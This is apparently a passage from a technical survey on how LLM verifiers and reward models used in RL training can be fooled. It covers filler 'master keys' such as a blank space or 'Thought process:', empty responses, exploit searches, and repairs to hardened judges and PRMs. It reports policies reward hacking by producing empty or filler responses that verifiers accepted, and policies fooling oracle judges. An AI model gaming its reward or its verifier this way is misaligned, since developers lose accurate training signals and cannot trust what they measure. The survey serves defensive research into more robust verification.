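| Responses that were correct | 15.4% | 19.0% | 6.2% | 12.8% |

The difference in wrong acceptances is unlikely to be due to chance on either dataset. The number of collapsed runs is weaker evidence, especially on GSM8K, where three collapsed runs against none could easily happen by chance.

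The hardened judge also resisted an exploit that the search had not targeted. Across both datasets, the original judge accepted 11,594 empty responses, and the hardened one accepted 74. This is encouraging because the policy was free to look for weaknesses beyond the researchers' strings.

Training can also fail in a way that the definition of collapse does not cover. By the end of training, responses averaged fewer than 30 words in two of the ten MATH runs with the hardened judge, compared with five with the original judge. One hardened GSM8K run ended with empty responses, although the judge had accepted only 68 wrong responses in total. A policy that earns no reward for any response gets no training signal to help it recover.

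The experiment does not measure wrong rejections directly, but the higher share of correct responses suggests that the hardened judge still rewarded enough correct solutions for the policy to learn. The correctness check was rough and looked for the reference answer in the response. The training results also do not show that variety helps. Random selection had already worked for Qwen3-30B, and in a separate experiment with Omni-Judge, even the original judge caused no collapse.

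### Repairing a process reward model with its own exploits

Shihab and Afrin applied a similar idea to Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. They trained the model briefly to give lower scores to the 44 exploits that their search had found under the mean readout, then searched again from scratch. The new search found one exploit, with a gain of 0.0012. The largest gain in the earlier search was 0.294. On MATH-500, the number of exploits fell from 41 to 0.

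In these first tests, the searches before and after the repair did not use matched sets of problems. A stricter version repaired the model on 53 problems and compared matched searches on 54 others. It also used a training objective that protects the model's ordinary scores:

loss = ordinary loss + λ × average of max(0, S(exploit) − S(original) + m)

S is a solution's score, m is the required margin between the scores of the original correct solution and the exploit, and λ is the weight of the penalty. With a margin of 0.10, if the original scores 0.70 and the exploit scores 0.85, the penalty is 0.25. The penalty is zero if the exploit scores at least 0.10 below the original.

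| Measure on the 54 other problems | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with an exploit | 8 | 2 to 4 |
| Largest gain | 0.333 | 0.177 to 0.212 |
| AUROC | 0.884 | 0.915 to 0.935 |
| Brier score | 0.342 | 0.365 to 0.385 |

The improvement was much smaller than the fall from 44 to 1 suggests, because the worst remaining exploit still produced more than half of the original gain.

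The repair improved AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct solution scores higher than a randomly chosen corrupted one. It worsened the Brier score, the average squared difference between a solution's score and its true label (1 or 0), because scores rose for both correct and corrupted solutions. The higher scores matter little if a developer only ranks solutions, but they could let more wrong solutions past a fixed acceptance threshold.

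Shihab and Afrin do not report how often the repaired model rejects correct solutions. It still ranked a correct solution above three corrupted versions every time, but the correct solutions had no added padding. The tests therefore do not show whether the model now scores a correct solution lower for containing harmless checks or restatements.

How the researchers collected the exploits made little difference. Training on random edits, on an exhaustive set or on only the strongest exploits worked at least as well as training on exploits from their more elaborate search. However, all 20 exploits found on the repair problems were wrong answers with added verification, so the experiment could not test whether a wider variety would help. The researchers also did not train a policy on the repaired model's scores. Developers who can change the readout can block most of these exploits on GSM8K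 without retraining by taking the minimum step score.

### A generator that writes harder errors

A fixed collection of exploits becomes outdated as the verifier improves. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, address this by training a PRM together with a generator, both based on Llama-3.1-8B. The generator rewrites a correct step from a MATH solution, and the PRM decides whether the result is correct. The PRM earns +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. The generator earns:

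- +1 if the step is wrong and the PRM accepts it
- 0 if the step is wrong and the PRM rejects it
- −1 if the step is still correct

An automatic check compares a step's numbers, named items and order of operations with those in the reference solution to decide whether the step is correct. The generator and the PRM take turns training. Half of the PRM's examples are correct steps, which discourages it from rejecting everything. The other half come from current and earlier versions of the generator, so that the PRM can still detect older errors.

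In a problem about rolling a die, the generator first miscounted the odd faces. Later it made a much less obvious mistake by taking a simple average of probabilities where the problem required a weighted average.

Juneja and colleagues report that the resulting PRM raised other models' accuracy by an average of 3.4 points more than the strongest PRM trained by another method. A plain average of their published scores for five mathematics benchmarks and four models gives a gain of about 2.3 points. The PRM also had higher precision and recall on human-labeled steps than PRMs trained by the other methods, so there is no sign that it caught more errors by rejecting more correct steps.

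The researchers also used the PRM to train Gemma-3-12B with GRPO. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 76.8% to 86.8%, compared with 80.0% when the reward depended only on the final answer and 83.0% with the strongest rival PRM. This is much better than the collapses seen with other PRMs, but the starting model could already solve most of these problems, which reduces the incentive to produce filler.

The method also has an important gap in handling filler, because the generator learns to write steps that contain errors, and an opening phrase or a restatement contains none. The published tests do not include filler, so they do not show whether the PRM would give such steps a high score.

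### Training reward models to ignore irrelevant features

Crome is meant to teach reward models to distinguish relevant features from irrelevant ones by training them on pairs of responses. In some pairs, a language model has changed something that should affect quality, such as factual accuracy, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. Other pairs differ mainly in irrelevant features such as style, and the reward model learns to treat them as ties. The first kind of pair matters because a model trained only on ties could satisfy the objective by giving every response the same score. Crome's developers tested the trained reward models on fixed benchmarks and by using them to pick the best of several responses.

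REFORM, presented at ACL 2026, uses a reward model's own scores to guide a language model toward responses that the reward model scores wrongly, such as a bad response with a high score, and then adds these responses to the training data. Its tests covered policy training as well as fixed examples, but they used data about helpful and harmless conversation, so they are weak evidence about mathematical filler. Both methods train models to rank responses, so measuring how often these models wrongly reject a response would require an acceptance threshold. The closest equivalent is a loss of accuracy in ranking good responses above bad ones, and no overall loss of this kind is reported for either method.

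### When correcting one bias strengthens another

Removing one weakness can lead a policy to exploit another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, demonstrated this by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on general chat prompts. They subtracted a length penalty from the reward model's score:

reward = score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

The experiment used λ values of 0, 4 and 8, with four runs for each. At λ = 8, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on the open-ended questions in TriviaQA fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU did not change. Without the penalty (λ = 0), confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused both changes.

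The researchers argue that shorter responses contain fewer expressions of doubt, which reward models already tend to score lower, so the penalty pushed the policy further toward responses that the reward model scored highly. The penalty may also have reduced accuracy by causing the policy to leave out useful reasoning to keep responses short.

Lamparth and colleagues also tested a published correction that removes the overall relationship between length and score. On a set of chat prompts, it reduced the average correlation across five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037, but length biases remained. Among responses to the same prompt, the four newer models now favored shorter ones. On GSM8K, all five models favored longer solutions, the four newer ones more strongly than before the correction. Removing the length direction from a reward model's internal representation worked better, but it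 also failed for one of the five models.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated only on a fixed set of responses can always distinguish a successful correction to a reward model from one that shifts the problem to another bias. Their proof keeps the reward model, the correction and the test responses the same, and changes only the policy that training starts from. The test score stays the same, but the corrected reward improves one policy and harms another because the two tend to write different responses. The researchers recommend comparing policies optimized before and after a correction, and measuring the corrected feature along with others, such as confidence. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with all the evidence needed to rule out such a shift.

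This limitation applies to the tests of Master-RM and the repaired PRM, which used only fixed responses or searches over chosen edits. The training runs with the hardened Qwen3-30B are stronger evidence because they counted every wrong acceptance, whatever text caused it. If the policy had switched from empty responses to another exploit, the count would have stayed high.

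## Whether accuracy predicts resistance to filler

Accuracy on ordinary responses only weakly predicts how well a verifier resists filler. Multi-sub RM, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-72B all have between 94.3% and 95.0% accuracy on one benchmark, but they accepted the ten master keys an average of 1.1%, 12.4% and 66.8% of the time, respectively.

### Twelve verifiers compared

Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built *VerifyBench*, a benchmark for verifiers that have a reference answer. They took questions on mathematics, logic and general reasoning from 41 sources and had 22 models answer them. At least two people labeled each response, and a more senior annotator settled disagreements. The final set has 1,000 questions, each with one correct and one wrong response.

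Zhao and colleagues ran the twelve verifiers from their master-key tests on this benchmark. They also measured most of the verifiers' agreement with human labels on a separate set of 500 responses. The last column repeats the average FPR on master keys.

| Verifier | VerifyBench accuracy | Kappa with human labels | FPR on filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 95.7% | – | 6.0% |
| Master-RM-32B | 95.2% | 0.87 | 0.8% |
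| Multi-sub RM | 95.0% | 0.91 | 1.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | – | 12.4% |
| Master-RM-7B | 94.5% | 0.90 | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3% | 0.88 | 66.8% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 0.90 | 14.6% |
| LLaMA3-70B | 92.5% | 0.81 | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.1% | 0.80 | 12.6% |
| Omni-Judge | 80.2% | 0.81 | 14.3% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 80.0% | 0.73 | 76.9% |
| General-Verifier | 67.7% | 0.70 | 9.7% |

The first seven verifiers are within 1.6 points of each other in accuracy, but their FPRs range from 0.1% to 66.8%.

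A rank correlation compares the order of the verifiers on two measures, and runs from −1 to 1. The correlation between accuracy and FPR is about −0.56, so more accurate verifiers tend to accept less filler. Some of this correlation comes from the two Master-RMs, which Zhao and colleagues trained to reject filler. Without them, it is about −0.40. Kappa predicts FPR no better than accuracy does, with a correlation of about −0.34 over the ten verifiers that have a kappa value.

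Twelve verifiers are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.9 to 0, or from roughly −0.8 to +0.3 without the Master-RMs. Even these intervals are too narrow, because calculating them this way assumes the verifiers are independent, but at least five are Qwen2.5 models or fine-tuned versions of them.

Leaving out one verifier, General-Verifier, also changes the correlation from −0.56 to −0.70, and the accuracy figure used for it is doubtful. When Huang and colleagues tested ten models on responses that a rule-based checker had not accepted, General-Verifier had the highest recall (0.86) and joint-highest precision (0.90). Its low score on VerifyBench may partly reflect how Zhao and colleagues ran it.

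### Why ordinary test sets miss the weakness

The responses in VerifyBench are models' attempts to answer the questions, so the benchmark contains little or no filler. Yan and colleagues list reward hacking among the problems it does not address.

Even a test set with some filler would barely reveal the problem. If a share f of the responses were filler, the overall accuracy would be

accuracy = (1 − f) × A + f × (1 − FPR)

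where A is the accuracy on ordinary responses and the FPR is the rate on filler. For Qwen2.5-72B, A is 94.3% and the FPR is 66.8%. If 5% of the test were filler, its accuracy would fall only to about 91%, still above the 89.1% that Qwen2.5-7B scores on ordinary responses. Filler would have to make up about 9% of the test before the 7B model, with its much lower FPR, overtook the 72B model.

Natural samples contain far less filler than that. Lyu and colleagues found it in about one in 9,200 responses from a policy before training. At that frequency, Qwen2.5-72B would lose less than 0.01 points of accuracy.

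Replacing accuracy with kappa or Youden's J would not help. When half of the responses are correct, as in VerifyBench, both measures equal 2A − 1, where A is accuracy, so they rank verifiers in the same order as accuracy does.

The weakness matters much more in training, where a policy can learn to submit filler every time. If Qwen2.5-72B makes both kinds of error equally often on ordinary responses, filler gets a higher average reward than an honest attempt on any question the policy solves less than about 69% of the time. With Multi-sub RM, filler would get a lower average reward than an honest attempt even on questions the policy never solves.

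### Accepting wrong answers and accepting filler

A developer might expect the FPR on ordinary wrong answers to be a better guide to resistance to filler than accuracy. Zhao and colleagues do not report this rate, but readers can calculate it from the accuracy and macro F1 they give for each verifier on VerifyBench-Hard, which has 291 correct and 709 wrong responses. Macro F1 is the average of two scores, one for acceptances and one for rejections, each combining precision and recall.

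Qwen2.5-72B had an accuracy of 78.3%, so 783 of its 1,000 verdicts were right. The only split of those 783 that gives its macro F1 of 72.63% is 164 correct acceptances and 619 correct rejections, so it accepted 90 of the 709 wrong responses. The table applies the same calculation to seven of the verifiers.

| Verifier | Wrong responses accepted | Correct responses rejected | Precision | J | Filler accepted |
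|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3% | 47% | 89% | 0.50 | 14.6% |
| Master-RM-7B | 11% | 28% | 74% | 0.62 | 0.1% |
| Multi-sub RM | 11% | 33% | 71% | 0.56 | 1.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 13% | 44% | 65% | 0.44 | 66.8% |
| LLaMA3-70B | 19% | 32% | 59% | 0.49 | 80.6% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 47% | 18% | 42% | 0.35 | 76.9% |
| General-Verifier | 56% | 35% | 32% | 0.09 | 9.7% |

Multi-sub RM and Qwen2.5-72B accepted nearly the same share of wrong responses, but their acceptance rates for filler differed by a factor of about 60. General-Verifier accepted more than half of the wrong responses and less than a tenth of the filler. Across all twelve verifiers, the rank correlation between acceptance rates for wrong responses and for filler is only about 0.41. The ability to recognize a wrong answer seems largely separate from the ability to recognize that a response contains no answer.

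Training on filler does not seem to have made Master-RM-7B stricter on the correct responses in the table. It rejected fewer of them than Multi-sub RM, its counterpart trained without the added filler.

### Verifiers that reject too much

A verifier that rejects every response has an FPR of 0 on any filler, but its J is 0 too. It would score 50% on VerifyBench and 70.9% on VerifyBench-Hard, where most responses are wrong. Yan and colleagues measured lower accuracy than this on VerifyBench-Hard for Qwen3-235B-A22B (70.6%), Qwen2.5-72B (62.4%) and Llama-3.3-70B (54.7%). They used a different prompt from Zhao and colleagues.

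Some of these low scores result from how Yan and colleagues chose the responses. They had five judges mark a large pool of responses and kept those that split the judges three to two. At least two judges were therefore wrong on each response, which limits the judges' average accuracy to about 60%. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B were among the five, but Qwen3-235B-A22B was not.

One real checker, the rule-based Math-Verify, comes fairly close to rejecting everything. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, it scored 76.0% on VerifyBench-Hard, almost as high as LLaMA3-70B at 77.1%. The same calculation from macro F1 shows that Math-Verify accepted only 2% of the wrong responses but rejected 78% of the correct ones, while LLaMA3-70B rejected 32% of the correct ones.

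A verifier can also have a low FPR on filler without being strict. Qwen2.5-0.5B had the lowest FPR on master keys in its family, but its accuracy on VerifyBench was only 55%, and its results on VerifyBench-Hard imply that it accepted at least two-thirds of the wrong responses. This does not fit Zhao and colleagues' hypothesis that the model compares texts literally. An FPR on filler is therefore hard to interpret without the FNR or J on ordinary responses.

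### Where accuracy still matters

Yan and colleagues tested whether a higher score on their benchmark leads to better training. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems with different verifiers, including four judges whose VerifyBench accuracy ranged from 61% to 95%:

- Llama-3.2-3B (61.0%)
- Qwen3-1.7B (81.1%)
- Qwen3-4B (92.0%)
- gpt-oss-20b (94.8%)

Policies trained with the two most accurate judges improved clearly on other mathematics tests. According to Gupta and Joshi, policies trained with the other two ended up worse than they started. This is good evidence that a very inaccurate judge is a poor choice, but it doesn't show where the threshold is, because no judge had an accuracy between 81% and 92%.

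It is also unclear why the weaker judges did harm. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy of 81.1% on VerifyBench corresponds to a J of 0.62. If its errors were random, the policy should still have improved, but more slowly. Either the policy learned to exploit the judge's errors, or the judge was much less accurate on the policy's responses than on the benchmark. Yan and colleagues did not test the judges on filler, so their results cannot show which explanation is correct.

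In a second experiment, Yan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on solutions that a verifier had accepted. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct wrote 64 solutions to each training question and received no reward, so it could not learn to exploit the verifier's mistakes. Filtering with gpt-oss-20b gave better results on three mathematics benchmarks than filtering with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which scored 73.1% on VerifyBench. Accuracy is most informative when a verifier is used this way, because the responses resemble those in an ordinary test set.

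Accuracy also matters because it includes wrong rejections, which a test with filler alone does not measure. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which 38.5% of the responses rejected by a rule-based checker were correct. Correcting such errors during training raised the final score from 51.82 to 54.46. The problem can grow as policies improve. Huang and colleagues found that rule-based checkers rejected correct responses from stronger models more often, and that recall fell to 78% on the difficult Skywork-OR1 problems.

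### A large gain in accuracy and a small gain in training

Chen and colleagues compared their xVerify models with Math-Verify on 6,122 responses to mathematics, multiple-choice, short-answer and classification questions. GPT-4o labeled each response twice, and people then checked the labels. Every xVerify model was at least 96.8% accurate, compared with 65.9% for Math-Verify. On a second set, built from seven other datasets and including responses from four new models, every xVerify model was at least 95.5% accurate, compared with 55.5% for Math-Verify. But Gupta and Joshi report that xVerify improved on Math-Verify by only 0.8 points when used to supply the reward.

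Most of the difference in accuracy came from questions that Math-Verify was not designed for, such as classification questions, where it was right only 29.7% of the time. On mathematics questions it scored 86.7%, while the xVerify models scored 94.6% to 96.6%. The relevant improvement for training on mathematics is therefore 8 to 10 points, not 31.

The policy can also reduce wrong rejections by adapting to the verifier. Gupta and Joshi note that policies learned to put their final answer in a LaTeX box so that Math-Verify would accept it. A test on fixed responses still counts formatting errors that would become rare during training.

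High accuracy is not necessary for resistance to filler. The smallest of the same models, xVerify-0.5B-I, scored 82.5% on VerifyBench, close to one of the judges that harmed the policy, but it accepted only 0.1% of filler in tests by Huang and colleagues. Its training labels may have helped, because Chen and colleagues counted a response as incorrect if it never settled on a clear answer, or if it was irrelevant to the question but happened to contain the right answer. Huang and colleagues also found the opposite combination. R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B had better static scores than the model it was trained from, but the policy exploited it and not the original model.

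### Precision or Youden's J

Researchers disagree about which summary measure to use when choosing a verifier. Gupta and Joshi report that Plesner and colleagues advise prioritizing precision, while *Rate or Fate?* advises maximizing J. The two rules can select different verifiers. On VerifyBench-Hard, GPT-4o has higher precision than Master-RM-7B (89% against 74%) but lower J (0.50 against 0.62), because it rejects nearly half of the correct responses.

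J is the better choice when errors are close to random, because it then determines how fast the policy learns. Between verifiers with similar J, the one with the lower FPR is preferable, because false positives did more damage in *Rate or Fate?*.

Precision is the better metric when a developer uses a verifier to filter training data, because it measures the share of selected examples that are correct. The developer can often make up for wrong rejections by sampling more solutions. This works less well if the verifier keeps rejecting correct solutions to the same questions, since those questions would be missing from the data.

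Precision measured on an easy test set can greatly overstate precision on hard training questions, where fewer responses are correct. At Master-RM-7B's error rates on VerifyBench-Hard, precision would be 87% if half of the responses were correct, but 26% if only 5% were correct.

The argument for precision is strongest when a policy can learn to repeat responses that the verifier wrongly accepts, but precision on ordinary responses does not show which verifiers are vulnerable to filler. GPT-4o has higher precision than Multi-sub RM, yet it accepts filler about 13 times as often. J has the same limitation. GPT-4o and LLaMA3-70B have nearly equal J on VerifyBench-Hard (0.50 and 0.49), but GPT-4o accepts 14.6% of filler and LLaMA3-70B accepts 80.6%. For RLVR, it makes sense to exclude verifiers that reward filler more than honest attempts before comparing the rest by J.

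A verifier with low precision can still be useful. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that used majority votes in place of reference answers, with a verifier whose precision was only 25% to 39%. Adjusting the weight of each vote based on the verifier's verdicts improved results for all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but discarding every response it rejected made results worse.

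## What a low false positive rate does not show

A low false positive rate (FPR) on filler is measured on particular strings, questions and settings, and another laboratory may not reproduce it. Zhao and colleagues found that General-Verifier accepted "Thought process:" on 87.0% of AIME problems, but Li and colleagues tested the same verifier with the same ten master keys and measured rates close to zero. Even a reproducible rate is weak evidence about untested strings, or about a policy whose responses change during training.

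### Two laboratories and the same ten keys

The disagreement concerns two trained verifiers, Omni-Judge and General-Verifier. The table compares how the two teams tested them on MATH.

| | Zhao and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Each verifier's default | The same wording |
| Questions | 5,000 | 11,400 |
| What counts as an error | Accepting one particular key | Accepting any of the ten keys |
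| Output | Readable verdict in at least 99.8% of ordinary cases | Limited to five tokens |
| Omni-Judge | 49.4% (blank space) | 0.01% |
| General-Verifier | 66.8% (blank space) | 0% |

Differences in the prompts do not explain the gap, because both papers print their prompts in full and the wording matches, down to a worked example about four-digit numbers in Omni-Judge's prompt. A faulty list of keys is also an unlikely explanation, because the same keys fooled general-purpose judges on 54% to 72% of questions on average in the tests by Li and colleagues.

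The way the rates are calculated does not explain the difference either. Li and colleagues count an attack as successful if any of the ten keys works, which should have made their rates higher. They also exclude questions on which the judge accepts a wrong answer before the attack, but they can have excluded very few, because their test sets range from 887 to 11,400 questions, which is 95% of the AIME and MATH collections.

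The best remaining explanation is how the teams read the verdicts. General-Verifier normally reasons before giving its verdict, and five tokens are too few for that reasoning. Li and colleagues found that judges always gave their verdict in the first word, but they tested only five general-purpose models and neither of these two verifiers.

A training experiment in the same paper supports this explanation for General-Verifier. When Li and colleagues used it to provide the reward, all five runs collapsed, and about half of the 8,000 responses in each run were wrong but rewarded. When a response was cut off or had no answer, the verifier supplied one in its own reasoning and then approved it. This result is much closer to the 66.8% than to the 0%. A separate test with fake headings fits the explanation less well, because General-Verifier accepted 99% of correct answers there, so the team must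 have been able to read its verdicts.

For Omni-Judge the conflict is harder to resolve. It normally copies out the student's final answer before writing TRUE or FALSE, so a five-token output limit should be too short for it as well. Yet Li and colleagues recorded it accepting 98.5% of correct answers and many of their own strings, so the limit did not make it reject everything. Perhaps Omni-Judge is harder to fool when it has to give a verdict at once, because it cannot first make up a final answer for an empty response. Nobody has tested this. Running both verifiers on the same questions with short and long output limits would settle much of the disagreement.

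Until then, a developer has good reason to test a verifier with the same code that parses its verdicts during training. Even that may not be enough to predict whether training will succeed. Huang and colleagues trained successfully with General-Verifier, but they used a larger policy and had a rule-based checker examine each response first.

### A test without errors

A test in which the verifier makes no errors does not prove that its error rate is zero. If a verifier accepts a share p of wrong responses, the chance that it accepts none of them in n independent random trials is

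(1 − p)^n

Setting this chance to 5% gives p ≈ 3 / n, a result called the rule of three. After 300 trials without an error, a true rate of up to about 1% is still plausible, because a verifier with that rate would make no errors in 300 trials about 5% of the time.

Several of the best results for robust verifiers come from tests of this size or smaller. In the append test, Li and colleagues found that Master-RM-7B accepted none of 200 wrong answers, with a confidence interval reaching 1.9%. The rule of three gives 1.5%, but they used a different formula. Their searches were unsuccessful on the hardened Omni-Judge with 50 candidates and on Qwen3-30B with 807, so the rule of three gives upper limits of about 6% and 0.4%.

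Rounding can also hide errors. Zhao and colleagues report rates to one decimal place, so a rate of 0.0% on the 5,000 MATH questions could still include two wrong acceptances.

The rule also assumes that the tester draws the trials at random from the cases the verifier will face. This is roughly true of the questions if they come from the same source as the training questions, but not of the filler strings, which a person thinks of or a program searches for. There is no population of filler from which they are a fair sample. Testing a colon on 10,000 more questions gives a better estimate of the colon's false positive rate but no information about the rate for "Thought process:".

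A verifier's false positive rate can depend on the questions. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, Multi-sub RM accepted no master keys on GSM8K or AIME in 22,520 verdicts. If these had been random trials, the rule of three would put its error rate below about 0.013%. On the open-ended questions of NaturalReasoning, the same verifier accepted a blank space 11.5% of the time and a colon 11.0%.

Even a small false positive rate (FPR) matters because training involves so many responses. A run of 1,000 steps with 256 responses each produces 256,000 responses. At an FPR of 0.1%, the verifier would reward 256 wrong responses if all of them were wrong, and 128 if half were. Ruling out an FPR of 0.1% would take about 3,000 random trials without a false positive.

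Whether 256 errors do any harm depends mainly on whether they reward text that the policy can learn to repeat.

### Covering most kinds of attack

Testers can try to make up for the lack of random sampling by testing many kinds of filler. Shihab and Afrin prove that this does not limit how bad the worst remaining attack can be unless the tests cover every kind.

They divide the possible attacks into cells, for example by type of edit and amount of added text. The severity of a cell is the largest exploit gain that any attack in it can achieve. Suppose a developer tests and repairs a share ρ of the cells, so that no attack in them gains more than ε. If U is the highest severity among the other cells, and the repair does not make those cells worse, then

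average severity ≤ ρ × ε + (1 − ρ) × U

More coverage therefore lowers the limit on the average. The worst case is the larger of ε and U, and ρ does not appear in it. For example, a developer with 25 cells could repair 24 perfectly and miss the one with the highest severity. Coverage would be 96%, but the worst attack would be as strong as before.

Shihab and Afrin illustrate this with a simulation of 576 cells. Severity is high in a few regions and low in most, with a maximum of 1. A search explores the cells, and the simulation then treats every cell it reaches as repaired, with a severity of 0.0167.

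| Cells covered | Worst remaining severity |
|---|---|
| 29% | 1.00 |
| 55% | 0.95 |
| 82% | 0.95 |
| 96% | 0.62 |
| 99.8% | 0.15 |
| 100% | 0.02 |

Raising coverage from 55% to 82% did not reduce the worst severity. At 96% coverage, the formula limits the average severity to about 0.04, but the worst remaining cell had a severity of 0.62. The average would matter if attacks came from random cells, but a policy in training tends to move toward whatever earns the most reward. The simulation assumes perfect repairs, so it illustrates the arithmetic and is not evidence about how real verifiers respond to repair.

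A real test tries only some of the attacks in each cell, so finding none that work does not prove the cell harmless. An attack may also belong to no cell because the tester did not think of its type. And a repair can make other cells worse, as apparently happened when hardening Omni-Judge with 50 strings made it far easier to fool with strings from other model families.

A guarantee requires an extra assumption about how quickly the exploit gain can change between similar attacks. Shihab and Afrin assume a measure of distance between attacks, including the questions they are used on, and a constant L such that the gain changes by at most L for each unit of distance. If every possible attack lies within a distance r of one that the tester has checked, and no checked attack gains more than ε, then

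worst gain ≤ ε + L × r

For example, with ε = 0.02, L = 2 and r = 0.05, no attack can gain more than 0.12. But L and r are hard to establish for text. Small changes in wording can affect a judge greatly, as when GPT-4o's rates differed widely between "Solution:" and "The solution". An L large enough to allow for such jumps would make the guarantee useless unless the tester had checked strings very close to every possible attack.

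### Error rates that move with the policy

A fixed verifier's false positive rate (FPR) can change during training because the policy's responses change. Suppose a verifier accepts 2% of ordinary wrong answers and 90% of responses that contain only a colon. If one wrong response in 10,000 is a lone colon, the FPR is about 2%. If training makes half of the wrong responses lone colons, the FPR rises to 46%. In one of the collapsed runs by Li and colleagues, the policy wrote coherent solutions for the first 150 steps and only empty responses about 20 steps later.

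A verifier's false positive rate (FPR) can also vary with the ordinary wrong answers it checks. Gupta and Joshi cite *Variation in Verification* (2026), in which a verifier's true negative rate, the share of wrong responses it rejects, fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the model writing the solutions became stronger, so its FPR rose from 32% to 83%. This is probably because stronger models make fewer obvious mistakes, so their remaining errors are more convincing. The verifier also rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter.

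This verifier had no reference answer, and the study compared different models instead of following one through training. A judge that can compare a wrong answer with a reference answer might lose much less. Gupta and Joshi therefore treat drift in reference-based verifiers as a hypothesis.

Studies of other kinds of reward do report drift during training. In one run that used the majority answer among the policy's own responses as the reference, the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within 260 steps while the average reward kept rising. In another study, a weak judge marked medical answers against a list of criteria, and the share of newly credited criteria that it credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65%. A stronger judge showed no such trend. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, the share of rewarded programs that were false positives also hardly changed, so drift may not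 occur in a given run and needs to be measured.

A related problem arises when a developer samples many solutions and keeps only the highest-scoring ones. An ROC curve plots a verifier's true positive rate against its FPR as the acceptance threshold changes. Gupta and Joshi cite a theoretical analysis in which the accuracy achievable with an imperfect verifier depends on the part of this curve where the FPR is close to zero. Measurements made with few samples cannot predict that part of the curve.

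Two verifiers with the same false positive rate at one threshold can have very different rates at a higher one. Suppose 10% of solutions are correct, and two verifiers each accept 80% of the correct solutions and 10% of the wrong ones. With either verifier, 47% of accepted solutions are correct. The developer then samples more solutions and raises the threshold until each verifier accepts only 20% of the correct ones. If one verifier now accepts 0.1% of the wrong solutions, 96% of its accepted solutions are correct. If the other gives its highest scores to solutions with a certain kind of padding, it may still accept 5% of the wrong ones, and then only 31% of its accepted solutions are correct.

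### Errors in the standard of truth

A false positive rate is only as reliable as the labels used to compute it, and GPT-4o, which often supplies those labels, accepts some filler. On GSM8K, it marks about 54% of responses as correct when they consist only of "Let's solve this problem step by step." If it labeled 100 such responses at that rate, a verifier that rejected them all would appear to have made about 54 false negatives, and one that accepted them all would appear to have a precision of about 54%.

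The same problem affects the oracle reward in training experiments if the oracle is a language model. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that trained policies on rewards from judges that reason before giving a verdict. The policies learned to write responses that also fooled the separate judge used as the oracle, and reached a win rate of 89.6% on a creative writing benchmark. A gap between the training reward and the oracle reward is therefore good evidence of reward hacking, but the absence of a gap is weaker evidence that no hacking occurred.

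Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges made such strongly correlated errors that together they were worth about two independent votes.

Reference answers can be wrong or incomplete too. One study that Gupta and Joshi reviewed built a set of supposedly wrong answers, of which 16.4% were actually correct. On that set, a perfect verifier would have a measured FPR of 16.4%, and a verifier with a measured FPR near zero would be rejecting correct answers. Gupta and Joshi also report wrong references for 11% of the solutions in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and for about 20% of the step labels in PRM800K, a dataset used to train process reward models.

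Sometimes whether a result is a false positive depends on what counts as correct. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* reports that the math-verify library accepted 10 of 60 wrong responses. All ten contained the right value in a sentence, but the study's stricter standard also required them to mark it as the final answer. Under a looser standard, the library would have made no errors on these 60 responses. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60, but it could read only 76 of the 100 responses in the full set, compared with 90 for math-verify.

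Replacement tests largely avoid these problems, but the difficulty returns when researchers measure errors on a policy's own responses, which someone has to label.

### A protocol for reporting results

Gupta and Joshi end their October 2026 survey with a list of what RLVR studies should report. The table gives the items most relevant to the limits above.

| What to report | Limit it addresses | What remains |
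|---|---|---|
| The verifier's version, settings and output limit, and the share of responses without a valid verdict | Conflicts between laboratories | The choice of questions and strings can still differ |
| Verdicts and code | Conflicts between laboratories | Someone has to repeat the analysis |
| FPR and FNR, or Youden's J with a confidence interval | Chance in small samples | The interval does not cover untested strings |
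| Error rates on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training | Drift | A collapse can begin and finish in between |
| Results of deliberate attacks on model-based verifiers | Unknown kinds of filler | The worst untested attack has no upper limit |
| Oracle reward next to the training reward | Drift and hidden reward hacking | The same text may fool the oracle |
| A check of the reference labels | Errors in the standard of truth | The people or models doing the check can make mistakes |
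| Several random seeds and more than one model family | Luck, and dependence on one policy | A stronger policy may find other exploits |

The output limit is a small item, but it would probably have exposed the difference between the two laboratories before any other item did. The item on model families addresses a widespread gap, since 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

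A developer could label a small sample of rewarded responses every few dozen training steps, looking especially at very short responses and text that recurs across questions. Measuring error rates only at the start and end of training would reveal a collapse too late to save the run.

The protocol includes attacks on the verifier but does not specify which strings to use, how many, or how much effort to put into the search. Two studies could follow it and still report FPRs that are not comparable. Publishing the strings, the method of choosing them and the rate for the most successful one would make the results easier to compare. It would not provide the limit on distance and change that a worst-case guarantee requires. Gupta and Joshi also list protecting the oracle itself from reward hacking as an open problem.
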